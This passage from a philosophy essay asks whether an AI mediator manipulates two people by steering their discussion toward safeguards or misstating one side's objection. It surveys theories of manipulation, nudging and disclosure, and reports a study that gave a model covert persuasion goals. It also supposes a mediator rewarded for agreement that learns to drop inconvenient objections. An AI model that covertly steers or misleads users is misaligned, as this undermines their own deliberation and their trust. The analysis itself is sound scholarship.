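Suppose researchers ran that test and found that a model steered Anna and Ben towards the safeguards whatever Ben's reasons were. They could not yet say that the model was manipulating anyone, because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

Philosophers mostly agree that manipulation differs from both coercion, as when a thief says "your money or your life", and rational persuasion, in which one person gives another honest reasons and leaves them to judge. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, though telling harmful manipulation from legitimate influence remains difficult.

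People who say they were manipulated usually mean it as a criticism, but few philosophers define manipulation simply as wrongful influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) treats identifying manipulation and judging it as separate tasks. For example, an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is may be right to do so. Anna and Ben's complaint therefore depends on whether the mediator manipulated them and, if it did, whether it had a good enough excuse.

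### What makes an influence manipulative

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity to reflect and deliberate. A case from Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, fits this definition well. A doctor does not want to give a scarce treatment to a 90-year-old patient who insists on having it. The doctor tells her, truthfully, that 10% of patients do not survive it, and she turns it down. Her decision depends on the wording, since she would have kept asking for the treatment if the doctor had described the same risk by saying that 90% survive.

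But people do many things without reflection when nobody has manipulated them. For example, a driver brakes when a passenger shouts a warning. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that we accept much of what others tell us at face value, and that telling people things is not usually manipulation. Sunstein can answer that a driver in an emergency needs very little reflection, so the shout engages it sufficiently. But then we have to know how much reflection a situation calls for before we can identify manipulation, and people who disagree about whether a case is manipulation will often disagree about how much reflection it calls for.

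Another account makes secrecy essential to manipulation. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. The troubling cases in their longer paper, *Online Manipulation*, include advertisements aimed at vulnerable teenagers, who see the advertisements without knowing they have been targeted.

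Some manipulation is open, however. In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father keeps telling his adult daughter Janice that he and her mother will be "sick with fear" if she goes to New York. Janice may know exactly what he is doing, but she still feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, raises a more general objection to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it. On that view, the salesman was not manipulating anyone, although he behaved just as he would have with a more gullible buyer.

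Perhaps, then, influence counts as manipulation because of the fault it produces in the other person. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. A person's attention falls short if they dwell too much on something less relevant to the choice they face. The classic case is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who leaves Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted jealousy.

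Nagging is a problem for this account. A teenager who nags for a new phone does not deceive his parents or give them a misplaced emotion, yet they may buy the phone just to get some peace. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle 2026) discusses a broader theory, which Noggle defended in a 2025 book, that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty state of mind or a choice against the person's own better judgement, such as giving in to nagging. It is doubtful that all manipulative pressure works like this, since some parents might calmly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone.

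On Klenk's 2021 definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons there may be for it. Klenk first called such influence "careless" but later preferred "indifferent", because manipulators often plan carefully. The salesman and the teenager both fit the definition because they use whatever works. A video site that recommends clips because they hold people's attention also fits.

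Klenk's definition also covers much that seems innocent. He agrees that dressing up for a job interview doesn't look like manipulation, but an applicant who wears a suit only because suits impress people appears to meet his conditions. He accepts that parents manipulate small children by getting them to do things without appealing to the reasons, and suspects that this is often permissible. His position is consistent, but it means Ben could be right that the mediator manipulated him and still have no grounds for complaint.

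Given these counterexamples, some philosophers have stopped looking for a definition. Shlomo Cohen, in the chapter *An Elusive Concept* (2025), suspects none will succeed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an influence can be more or less like the clear cases of manipulation, depending on features such as whether it is open, whether it exploits a weakness, and how far it departs from what people expect in the situation. People expect a mediator to report both sides fairly, so a false summary from a mediator would be closer to a clear case than the same words from a campaigner.

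### Verdicts on the three versions

We begin with a human mediator, Clare, because nobody doubts that humans have motives. Clare remembers Ben saying that a doctor should never help to end a life, and she knows that this matters to him. The table shows whether she manipulates Anna and Ben.

| What makes influence manipulative | Open offer | Silent selection | False summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| It engages reflection too little (Sunstein) | No | Unclear | Probably |
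| It is hidden and exploits a weakness (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No | Probably not, if the omission is easy to notice | Only if Anna or Ben fails to see through it |
| It aims to induce a fault (Noggle) | No | Yes, if Clare thinks the safeguards are getting too much attention | Yes |
| It is indifferent to reasons (Klenk) | Only if Clare chose it just because it works | Only if Clare chose it just because it works | Yes, in almost any realistic case |

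The open offer tells Anna and Ben how much of their dispute the factual question covers, and they can decline to start there. Only on Klenk's account might the offer still be manipulative. If Clare uses this wording purely because people who hear it sign more agreements, she meets his definition, although another mediator might say the same words out of respect and not meet it. Klenk defines manipulative action but leaves open what it takes for someone to have been manipulated, so Clare could act manipulatively without Anna and Ben coming to any harm.

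In the false summary, Clare tries to give Anna and Ben a belief she knows is false, so Noggle's account applies directly. Sunstein's fits less neatly, because they might reflect carefully after hearing the summary, though on the wrong question. He also discusses deception separately from manipulation and might call this deception instead. On Susser and colleagues' account, Clare manipulates them only if the trick works. Ben knows what he said, so he may correct her at once, and then she has only attempted to manipulate him. Anna is more vulnerable because, although she heard Ben's objection too, after an hour of talking she might trust the mediator's summary over her own memory.

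The accounts disagree most about the silent selection. Clare gets Anna and Ben to reflect a great deal, but only about panels and training. That would be enough to redesign the safeguards but not to decide whether to support the bill.

It is also not obvious that Clare hides anything. Ben can hear her questions, and he can easily notice that nobody has mentioned doctors for half an hour. He may be too polite to bring them up again, which would be a kind of weakness. But Klenk asks what has to be hidden for an influence to count as covert: the intended outcome, the way it works on people, or how it came about. If Clare earns a bonus for each settlement and has not told them, she is choosing the topic openly but hiding her reason, and that might be enough to change the verdict.

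Noggle's point about attention depends on Ben's threshold for pressured deaths. If his threshold is 2%, an hour on the safeguards is well spent. If he has no threshold, the hour draws his attention to something irrelevant to his choice, though it may still be useful to Anna. On Noggle's original account, whether Clare is manipulating anyone depends on her own standards. If she thinks the question about doctors deserves at least as much time but avoids it anyway, she is trying to produce a pattern of attention that she herself considers faulty.

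For Klenk, whether she is manipulating Ben depends on why she left the doctors out. She may believe that Ben already understands his own objection and has more to learn about safeguards. In that case she cares which reasons he sees, and she isn't manipulating him. If she avoids the subject only because it makes people shout, she is. Or she may ask about safeguards because her last six cases settled that way, and never have thought about leaving the doctors out. Then she isn't trying to mislead anyone, so she isn't manipulating Ben on Noggle's original account, but she is on Klenk's. An AI mediator trained to produce agreement is in much the same position as she is then.

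### Can a question about facts manipulate anyone?

Clare might defend herself by saying that a factual question makes people think, which is the opposite of manipulating them. She has a point. Tech and Social Cohesion's *The AI changed my mind. Should it?* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Jonathan Stray as saying that better facts and arguments should persuade people, and that "a news bot that could never change your views would be dysfunctional". If Ben opposed the bill because he distrusted the safeguards, and good evidence changed his mind, showing him that evidence was not in itself manipulation.

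But the defence fails as a general rule. Gorin argues that a manipulator who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work best. In one of his cases, a presidential candidate called Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gases, which most of her voters oppose. She finds out which other policies are popular, argues for them persuasively and wins. Gorin thinks she manipulated the people who voted for her because of those policies, even if the policies were right and the voters had good reasons and acted on them.

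In another case, a speaker gives a friend sound advice and good arguments for two months to win enough trust that the friend will believe an outrageous lie. Then the speaker has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks the advice was manipulative all along.

One could reply that nothing is wrong with the arguments in either case. Green's fault was hiding what she planned to do with power, and the friend only received good advice from someone with a bad plan. This seems right about the friend, whom it is odd to call a victim. But it doesn't excuse Clare, because her silent selection resembles Green's campaign. Voters heard good arguments about the popular policies and nothing about the one they would have rejected, just as Anna and Ben hear good evidence about safeguards and nothing about doctors. The main difference is that Green kept a secret, whereas Clare leaves out something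 Ben has already said, which makes the omission easier to notice but harder for her to excuse as an oversight.

People can also mislead by choosing which truths to mention. In *Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein imagines a homeowner who stresses to a naive buyer that the house has needed no repairs in ten years, although it will clearly need plenty in the next six months. The statement is true, but the seller has still deceived the buyer. Not every omission misleads, since nobody can mention everything. *ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, defines a "misleading omission" as a selectively incomplete response that gives a false impression about something important, and does not count incompleteness alone.

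By that standard, the silent selection is harmless as long as Anna and Ben remember that they have discussed only part of their dispute. It becomes misleading if Anna concludes from an hour of questions that the safeguards are all Ben cares about. She may then offer him a stricter panel and feel cheated when he still opposes the bill. Ben is less likely to be mistaken about his own objection, so Anna is the one more likely to be misled, like the buyer in the house sale.

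### When the mediator is simply wrong

A mediator can produce the false summary in good faith. Suppose Ben talks for ten minutes about lonely patients and mentions doctors in a single sentence, which Clare takes for a figure of speech. She believes that he and Anna disagree only about the safeguards, and she says so. Sunstein distinguishes inadvertent falsehoods from lies, though the speaker may still have been reckless or negligent.

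On Noggle's original account, Clare has not manipulated anyone either, because she holds the belief she passes on. But some philosophers who share his general approach judge the fault objectively, by whether the belief is false or the reason is bad, whatever the influencer thinks. Without a requirement that the influencer means to mislead, this version counts honest mistakes as manipulation, which seems too harsh. A doctor who misreads an X-ray and recommends the wrong operation has made a serious error, but the patient would not normally call it manipulation.

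Some influence falls between an honest mistake and a trick. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks a person can manipulate by aiming to get their way and being reckless about how they do it. If Clare wants a settlement and has not bothered to check her summary with Ben, she is closer to Baron's reckless manipulator than to the doctor. How she responds to correction also matters. Suppose Ben says, "That isn't all I said." If Clare apologises and adds his objection to the summary, she has probably made a mistake. If she thanks him and then repeats in her closing statement that everyone agrees on the principle, it is much harder to believe that she misheard.

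Ben has a fair complaint in either case, because the summary misrepresents him, and an agreement based on it may not last once he reads the summary properly. Calling it manipulation also accuses Clare, or whoever built the mediator, of wrongdoing, but Ben does not need to prove that accusation to have the summary corrected.

### Does an AI need intentions to manipulate?

People disagree about whether language models have intentions, so an account that depends on motives may not apply to an AI mediator. Some writers still require intention. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) defines manipulation as an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to change it, and deniability. A company that sells an AI mediator could easily have the incentive, because a high rate of agreement attracts customers. It could also deny manipulating anyone, since its product only asked about safeguards.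 But if nobody at the company wanted Ben's objection to disappear, and the model cannot want anything, then Ben was not manipulated under this definition, even if the same thing happens in ten thousand conversations.

That conclusion is hard to accept, and conscious intention may be too strict a requirement even for humans. The philosopher Kate Manne describes a woman named Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. Joan is plausibly trying to make them feel guilty, although she does not consciously intend to.

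Klenk's 2024 paper shows how manipulation might arise without anyone intending it. A company can have software test many versions of a web page and automatically adopt the one that sells most. The winning page may contain a trick that nobody at the company chose or even noticed. Klenk argues that his account covers such cases because one can ask what a means of influence is for without asking what anyone intended. On his account, a feature is manipulative if the software keeps it because it raises sales and would have kept it whether or not it showed customers any reason to buy.

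An AI mediator could develop in the same way. If its developers reward agreement, and conversations about doctors end in agreement less often, the model could gradually stop raising the subject. To detect this, Klenk suggests comparing what a system says with what it would have said if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that particular person. A mediator with that aim would surely ask Ben about doctors. If the real one never does, that is some evidence of indifference, although a poor model might simply have failed to understand him.

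Changing the reward could help distinguish these explanations. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) suggests separating strategic from non-strategic manipulation by whether a model responds to incentives to inform or manipulate people. Researchers could train one copy of a mediator to produce agreement and another to produce summaries that both parties accept as accurate, then give both the same conversation. If only the copy trained for agreement drops Ben's objection, misunderstanding is a poor explanation.

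Klenk's approach may count too much as manipulation. He acknowledges a risk that it will classify all generative AI as manipulative, because a model that produces likely text is indifferent to truth and reasons. The label would then be useless for telling a good mediator from a bad one. Comparing the mediator with a system that aims to reveal reasons helps with this problem. If both would say the same thing, we have no evidence that the mediator is indifferent. Rewarding a mediator for agreement doesn't prove indifference either, because it can also win endorsements by describing a disagreement accurately.

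Researchers who test AI systems mostly avoid the question of intent by measuring behaviour. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. But in their experiments, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, they supplied the aim themselves by giving Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal concerning public policy, finance or health. In one condition they also told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another not to deceive anyone. They counted the manipulative cues in its messages and measured whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. How often the model used such cues did not consistently predict how likely it was to succeed.

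These experiments show what a model can do when somebody gives it a hidden agenda, but they provide less evidence about a mediator that nobody has told to steer. Counting cues could also miss the silent selection, in which every message is a fair question but the mediator leaves out a question it should ask. Klenk similarly notes that "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an ordinary reminder, and the text alone does not show which.

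*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) includes a gap between stated and hidden purposes in its classification of emotional manipulation by AI. For example, a system might offer help while steering the user to an outcome. This gap is useful to look for because people can check for it without deciding what goes on inside a model. If a company advertises a mediator that helps people understand each other, but selected it for how often people reach agreement, anyone with access to the development records can see the gap.

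The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several other ways of dealing with intent. One is to say that technology manipulates only in a looser sense. Another is to call a system manipulative if its designers did not take enough care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. This second approach seems the most practical for an AI mediator, because it doesn't require a theory of machine minds or imply that every language model is manipulative. It does need a standard of care, but even a modest one would be informative, such as requiring developers to check whether summaries keep objections like Ben's. If the developers checked and fixed the problems they found, an occasional false summary is a mistake. If they never checked because the agreement figures were good, they were reckless in roughly Baron's sense.

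### Does a good aim excuse it?

A mediator that steers away from doctors may prevent a shouting match, which is a benefit. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. More hold that it is wrong to some extent but that other considerations can outweigh this. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He may well have done the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way to help her. Akbulut and colleagues similarly hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, even when the outcome is good, because it does not respect a person's ability to deliberate.

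Cohen argues that manipulation is not typically bad, and that it seems so because people think of the most extreme examples. Much of what he counts as manipulation just makes social life easier, as when someone uses a little charm to put a nervous guest at ease. Similarly, hardly anyone would object to a mediator who changes the subject when voices rise. But if the word covers this much, we still need to know which manipulation is wrong, and keeping a party's main objection out of the discussion is more serious than charming a guest.

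Gorin describes a case in which he thinks manipulation is not wrong at all. A severely depressed patient cannot bring herself to make the choice her own considered judgement supports, so her doctor words the options to get her to make it. Gorin considers this acceptable because the patient is not responding properly to reasons at the time, and because she has good reason, from her own point of view, to make that choice. Neither condition holds for Ben. He can follow an argument, and from his point of view an agreement that ignores his objection is a bad one. If he were too angry to listen, the first condition might hold for a few minutes, but the second still would not.

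How much a good aim can excuse manipulation also depends on why manipulation is wrong. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two reasons. The first, from Kant, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare, because manipulation replaces people's own choices with those of outsiders who know less about their lives. Preventing hostility does not answer the first objection, though it might outweigh it. It partly answers the second, since a mediator may be better than Ben at predicting when a conversation will turn nasty. But the mediator is not better than Ben at judging which laws he can accept, and an agreement on the bill depends on that judgment.

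The good aim is also a weaker excuse when something more honest would achieve it. The open offer takes one extra sentence and still lets Anna and Ben begin with the calmer subject. A defender of the silent selection would have to show that mentioning the doctors question starts the fight, which may be true of some pairs but should not be assumed. If Ben were about to hit someone, Clare could reasonably say almost anything to get him out of the room, and she could leave doctors out for ten minutes while he calmed down. But by the time he and Anna are reading a joint statement, they are calm, and that danger no longer excuses the omission.

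## Is factual reframing a nudge, and does disclosure make it acceptable?

A mediator has to ask some question first, and whichever it asks will influence the conversation. One could therefore argue that the mediator does nothing wrong by choosing, without saying so, the question that keeps people calm. Supporters of nudging make the same argument about cafeterias and pension forms. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularized nudging in *Nudge* (2008). In one of their main examples, a cafeteria puts healthy food where customers reach it first, and more of them choose it, although they can still take whatever they like.

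Thaler and Sunstein call the context in which people decide "choice architecture". A nudge is any feature of that context that predictably changes people's behaviour without forbidding an option or significantly changing their economic incentives. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice*, discuss two problems with this definition. Taken literally, it would allow a cafeteria to "nudge" customers by giving them an electric shock when they reach for the cake, since pain is not an economic incentive. The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch therefore added that a nudge must not make the other options appreciably more costly in any way, including time, trouble and social disapproval. The original definition also covers accidents, such as a layout that happens to favour fruit. Hansen and Jespersen reserve the word for deliberate attempts to influence people.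 (With an AI mediator, the attempt may be its developers' and not its own.)

Opening with the safeguards fits the definition of a nudge fairly well, provided that it changes how such conversations go, because Ben can still easily bring up doctors. Leaving doctors out altogether also fits, as long as he can raise the subject himself. But if the system accepts only answers to its own questions, it is no longer nudging him, because it has removed an option. If Ben would have to interrupt three times and look obstructive, raising the subject may also be too socially difficult for this to count as a nudge.

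Under the literal definition, even the false summary might be a nudge, because it leaves Anna and Ben free to say and sign what they like. A label that lies about the calories in a salad might be one too. Showing that something is a nudge doesn't show that it is acceptable. Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, complains that the many meanings of "nudging" get in the way of useful discussion.

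### Four kinds of nudge

Hansen and Jespersen sort nudges by the type of thinking they influence and by whether they are transparent. Psychologists commonly distinguish automatic thinking, which is fast and effortless, from reflective thinking, which is slow and deliberate. Hansen and Jespersen hold that every nudge acts on automatic thinking, but that some do so to change what people then reflect on. A nudge is transparent if the person could reasonably be expected to work out its purpose and method from the nudge itself. The examples in the table are theirs.

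| | Transparent | Not transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes what people reflect on | "Look right" painted on London streets | Clever wording of the risks of a medical treatment |
| Changes behaviour without reflection | Relaxing music while passengers board a plane | Smaller plates in a cafeteria, so that people eat less |

All three versions of the running example give Anna and Ben something to think about, so they belong in the first row. The open offer is transparent, because the mediator names both subjects and asks whether to begin with one of them. The false summary isn't transparent, because although Ben can see that it is wrong, he can't tell whether the mediator misheard him or is trying to get rid of his objection.

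The silent selection is harder to classify. Ben hears every question, so he can work out the method. But the mediator might be asking about safeguards because it thinks they matter most, because it is trying to calm him, because its developers rewarded agreement, or because it has lost track of what he said. If he can't reasonably be expected to know which reason applies, the silent selection belongs with the clever wording of medical risks, which Hansen and Jespersen classify as manipulation of choice. That label depends on treating hidden influence as manipulative, which is disputable. A maths teacher may also hide her purpose when she starts with an easy problem to build her pupils' confidence, but few people would call her manipulative.

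### Is some framing unavoidable?

Thaler and Sunstein argue that no arrangement of a choice is neutral. A cafeteria has to put its food somewhere, so they call opposition to all nudging a "literal non-starter". Conversation is similar. If the mediator had opened with doctors, it would have drawn attention away from the safeguards. Even asking "What matters most to you?" prompts people to rank concerns they might not want to rank.

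Hansen and Jespersen reply that this argument blurs the difference between a context that happens to influence people and a person who sets out to influence them. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't justify killing anyone. Someone who chooses to influence people is responsible for that influence, even if something else would have influenced them instead.

The mediator must choose an opening, but its reasons can be good or bad. It has a good reason to start with the safeguards if Ben is worried about pressure and has not seen the evidence, and a worse one if it starts there only because pairs who do so sign more agreements. Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, makes a related distinction between nudges that help people act on their own considered preferences and nudges that benefit others at their expense, and finds the first kind less worrying. Helping Ben learn something he wants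 to know is the first kind of nudge, while keeping him off the subject of doctors for the sake of social harmony is the second kind if he would rather argue about it.

The unavoidability argument also doesn't fully justify the silent selection. A cafeteria can have only one layout at a time, but a conversation has many turns. The mediator has to ask about something first, but it can easily include the doctors at some point in the hour, and nothing forces it to give a false summary.

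The mediator can also offer more than one frame, as it does in the open offer, or let Anna and Ben decide where to start. Neither approach is perfectly neutral, but the mediator still has reason to prefer a fairer opening. The open offer mentions the safeguards first and proposes starting with them, and it leaves out other subjects that might matter, such as the quality of hospice care. The mediator could vary the order between conversations and ask whether it has missed anything.

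Defenders of nudging add that people remain free to choose otherwise. Hansen and Jespersen think this conflicts with the case for nudging, which is that people often fail to act on their considered preferences. If that is true, we can't assume that people will easily resist a nudge. Ben is free to bring the conversation back to doctors, but if the silent selection reliably keeps conversations calm, that is presumably because people in his position usually don't.

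### Control over one's own deliberation

Hausman and Welch's main objection is that nudges "may threaten the individual's control over her own choosing" (quoted in Gingerich 2015, *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*). In a longer passage, which Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they compare a driver who wears a seat belt only because someone has coerced her with a man who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has still chosen from a limited set of options, while the man has not chosen in the same sense. Hausman and Welch conclude that shaping people's choices for their own benefit is "alarmingly intrusive" to the extent that it reduces their control over their own evaluations.

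Suppose the mediator announced that nobody may discuss doctors today. This would restrict Ben more than the silent selection does, but he would know what he couldn't discuss and could refuse to take part. With the silent selection, he can say anything, but the mediator influences which reasons he and Anna weigh, and they may not realise how much.

Anna and Ben hear the questions and judge the answers for themselves, so the comparison with subliminal messages goes too far. The mediator is more like a chair who sets a meeting's agenda. People accept that a chair has this power if they can see the agenda and add to it. Anna and Ben can do both in the open offer, so Hausman and Welch's objection has little force there, but it has more against the silent selection. Anna also steers the conversation whenever she changes the subject, but Ben knows which side she is on and can allow for it, whereas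 he expects the mediator to be neutral.

Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, adds that such nudges try to correct flaws in deliberation through the same mental mechanisms that create the flaws. A mediator would do this if it thought that anger had narrowed Ben's attention to doctors, and responded by narrowing it to safeguards. Hausman points out that calling a choice flawed requires a standard of correctness. He doubts that people's own preferences can provide one, because behavioural economists have found that people don't rank their options in a stable order. The mediator would therefore need some other basis for deciding that Ben thinks about doctors too much, and it probably couldn't get one without discussing doctors with him.

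### Nudges that make people more responsive to reasons

Some nudges may improve deliberation. Levy (2017), in *Nudges in a post-truth world*, defends "nudges to reason", which change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence. His main example is the choice of who corrects a false belief. In one study he describes, a correction of myths about Barack Obama's policies worked on conservatives when a conservative think tank and news channel delivered it, but made their attitudes towards Obama more negative when the sources were liberal. In another, corrections of myths about Obama's health reform worked on both liberals and conservatives when they came from Republicans, who had no political interest in defending the reform.

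Levy argues that choosing the messenger does not bypass people's reasoning, because paying attention to the source is part of reasoning well. A critic could object that evidence has the same weight whoever presents it, but it makes sense to trust people who have been right before, and a claim is more credible when the speaker would have preferred to deny it. In Levy's view, a mental process is a proper part of reasoning if it regularly and reliably supports better deliberation, and a nudge that appeals to such a process threatens a person's autonomy no more than an argument does.

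A mediator could use this kind of nudge with Ben by telling him about a hospice doctor who campaigns against assisted dying but accepts, after reviewing the cases, that the panels catch most pressure from relatives. Ben would be right to take this doctor's opinion seriously. But if the mediator had searched through twenty such doctors to find the only one who thought so, it would be exploiting Ben's good sense.

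Whether a factual crux meets Levy's condition depends on what the person could learn from it. The question about safeguards meets the condition for Ben if some realistic answer would bear on his view of the bill, the mediator gives him honest evidence, and the discussion doesn't make him less responsive to his other reasons. If he shares Anna's threshold, good evidence for her estimate would give him a reason to change sides, and a question that led him to consider that evidence would be a nudge to reason.

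If Ben has no threshold, the question could be a nudge to reason for Anna but not for him, even though both hear the same words. The mediator needs to ask them about their thresholds to find out. The false summary fails Levy's condition for both, because it gives Anna false evidence about what Ben believes.

Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that nudges to reason respect autonomy. In his reply, *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy agreed that people can use such nudges deceptively, but said that this is equally true of arguments. The reply works as a defence of nudges as a class, but it doesn't justify a mediator using good evidence about one question to hide another, because that would be objectionable whether one called it a nudge or an argument.

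Levy went further in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019) and argued that most nudges give people reasons. On this account, a default or a frame works as an implicit recommendation, which it is often sensible to follow. This describes a mediator's questions well. If the mediator spends an hour on safeguards, Anna and Ben may reasonably infer that it thinks safeguards matter most. If it chose them only because people shout less about them, that inference is wrong, and the mediator has led them to it. Levy accepts that an inappropriate frame can undermine autonomy by presenting people with bad reasons. So although he is unusually friendly to nudges, he has grounds for criticising the mediator's undisclosed selection.

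### A general notice or a statement at the time

Disclosure might remove the problem, depending on what is disclosed. Thaler and Sunstein borrow a "publicity principle" from the philosopher John Rawls: a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend in public. Hansen and Jespersen consider this too weak. A company could satisfy it by being ready to defend its AI mediator's methods if a journalist asked, without telling Anna and Ben anything.

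Bovens distinguishes two kinds of transparency. A government has type interference transparency if it announces that it uses a certain method of influence, and token interference transparency if people can recognise each use of the method when it happens. His example is a health campaign that splices subliminal pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme. The government could announce this policy, but viewers still could not notice any of the pictures, and they would have to trust the government not to add advertisements for itself before the next election.

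A general notice that "this assistant may reframe issues" provides only the first kind of transparency. Ben doesn't learn which of his claims the mediator will reframe, or when. An hour later, he may not realize that this is why nobody has mentioned doctors. When it reframes the issue, the mediator could instead say, "Ben, you also said that a doctor should never help to end a life. May I leave that aside for twenty minutes and ask about the safeguards? People tend to argue less that way." Ben then knows which claim the mediator is setting aside, for how long and why, and he can refuse.

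Bovens does not insist on explicit statements like this. He worries that a billboard beside the cafeteria counter explaining why the salad comes first would make the arrangement less effective. He suggests that it may be enough if a watchful person could recognise the nudge and its purpose, which would also protect minorities who never wanted the government to nudge them.

The silent selection may not pass even this weaker test, because a watchful Ben would notice the missing subject but might still not know the mediator's purpose. The test also protects people less in private than in public. Thousands of people walk through a public cafeteria, so one suspicious customer can complain on behalf of the rest, but nobody may be watching the mediation except Anna and Ben, who are busy arguing. That is a good reason to ask a mediator for an explicit statement, even if a cafeteria doesn't need to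 post one.

Banerjee and John (2020) call a nudge that includes an element of reflection a "nudge plus". The open offer is close to this because the mediator mildly pushes Anna and Ben by suggesting they start with the safeguards, but also gives them a reason to consider whether that is where they disagree.

### What happens when people know about a nudge

Bovens wrote that nudging techniques "work best in the dark". If he is right, a mediator that disclosed its reframing would lose some of the benefit. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed experiments on whether disclosure weakens nudges. Most of them tested defaults, which are options that take effect unless people choose something else. The researchers told some participants about the default, told others nothing, and compared their choices.

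George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) did this with hypothetical decisions about end-of-life treatment. Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) used real money, with a default that encouraged participants to donate €8 of their €10 fee. Neither experiment found that disclosure had a significant effect on people's choices, and most later ones didn't either. Two field experiments on healthier food had the same result when a shop rearranged the products and told customers it had done so.

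In some experiments, however, disclosure has changed a nudge's effect. Gråd and colleagues (2021) used a default to encourage participants to give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. Of the participants who were not told about the default, 62% gave something, compared with 50% of those who were told. Disclosure also weakened a nudge that used other people's behaviour to encourage participants to choose a riskier lottery. But some of the messages that Paunov and colleagues tested made people more likely to accept the default.

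Michaelsen concludes that disclosure generally does not make nudges less effective, but he has serious reservations. Many participants did not understand the disclosure. In several studies, only about half or fewer correctly answered a simple multiple-choice question about it. In two experiments by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed the preselected option unprompted, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out.

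A small experiment can find that disclosure makes no difference even when a nudge works only on people who don't notice it. Suppose a default raises donations by 20 percentage points among people who don't notice it and has no effect on people who do. If a third of people notice it, the average effect is about 13 points (20 × 2/3). If disclosure raises the share who notice to 60%, the effect falls to 8 points (20 × 0.4). A small experiment could easily miss this five-point drop. *Nudgeability* (2021) cites several meta-analyses in which nudges have modest effects, which makes any reduction harder to detect.

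The messages may also have pressured participants. One told them that going along with the nudge would "guarantee" that the researchers could meet their objectives. Many participants were online workers whose pay depended on researchers' approval. In one study by Paunov and colleagues, the message alone changed behaviour more than the default did. An AI mediator might have a similar problem if it announced its plan so confidently that Ben felt it would be uncooperative to refuse.

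The timing of disclosure seems to matter for trust. In two experiments, people thought worse of whoever had designed the choice when they learned about the nudge only afterwards. Other studies found no such effect when people knew from the start. These were also studies of defaults, but Ben could easily react the same way if he read the transcript the next day.

None of the experiments in Michaelsen's review tested a conversation, and there are reasons to expect a different result in one. In most of them the stakes were low, such as a few minutes of extra work or a small donation from money the participant had no plans for. Michaelsen suspects that the effect of disclosure depends largely on whether the nudge fits the person's values. Someone who mildly approves of charity has little reason to resist a default donation when told about it, but Ben has a strong reason to resist a discussion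 that leaves out his main objection.

Disclosure also works differently in a conversation than with a default. A person can read a message about a default and still do nothing, which leaves the default in place. But when a mediator tells Ben that it has set aside his view of doctors, it brings the subject back. If the agreement depended on nobody thinking about doctors, disclosure ought to make it less likely, and a study shouldn't count that as a failure. Once it discloses this, the mediator has moved from the silent selection to something very close to the open offer, though Ben still has to feel able to say no.

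## Can reframing change what people take their own values to be?

Ben can ask to go back to the subject of doctors only if he still thinks it matters. After an hour discussing the safeguards, he might believe that pressure on patients was his real worry all along. The mediator may have helped him understand himself or given him a new view that he mistakes for his old one.

### Discovering values or making them

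On one view, Ben has his values before the mediator speaks, just as he has a blood type, and both he and the mediator can be wrong about them. Suppose he says that a doctor should never help to end a life, but he would support an assisted-dying law under which no patient ever felt pressured. He has overstated his principle, and a mediator who says "It sounds as if pressure is what really troubles you" corrects his mistake. If he would oppose even that law, the mediator has introduced a mistake by saying the same thing.

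The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thought that self-descriptions do more than this. In *Self-interpreting animals* (2012), an essay that dates from the 1980s, he takes from Heidegger and Gadamer the idea that how people interpret themselves partly makes them who they are. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man*, he writes that the person we are trying to interpret is "itself partly constituted by self-interpretation". A person, unlike a rock, may change when described differently. For example, a woman who turned down a promotion might now feel vaguely unhappy. If she decides that she envies the colleague who took the job, she will start to watch him and resent his successes. If she decides that she regrets her own caution, she may apply for something else. Her feelings a month later will depend partly on which description she chose.

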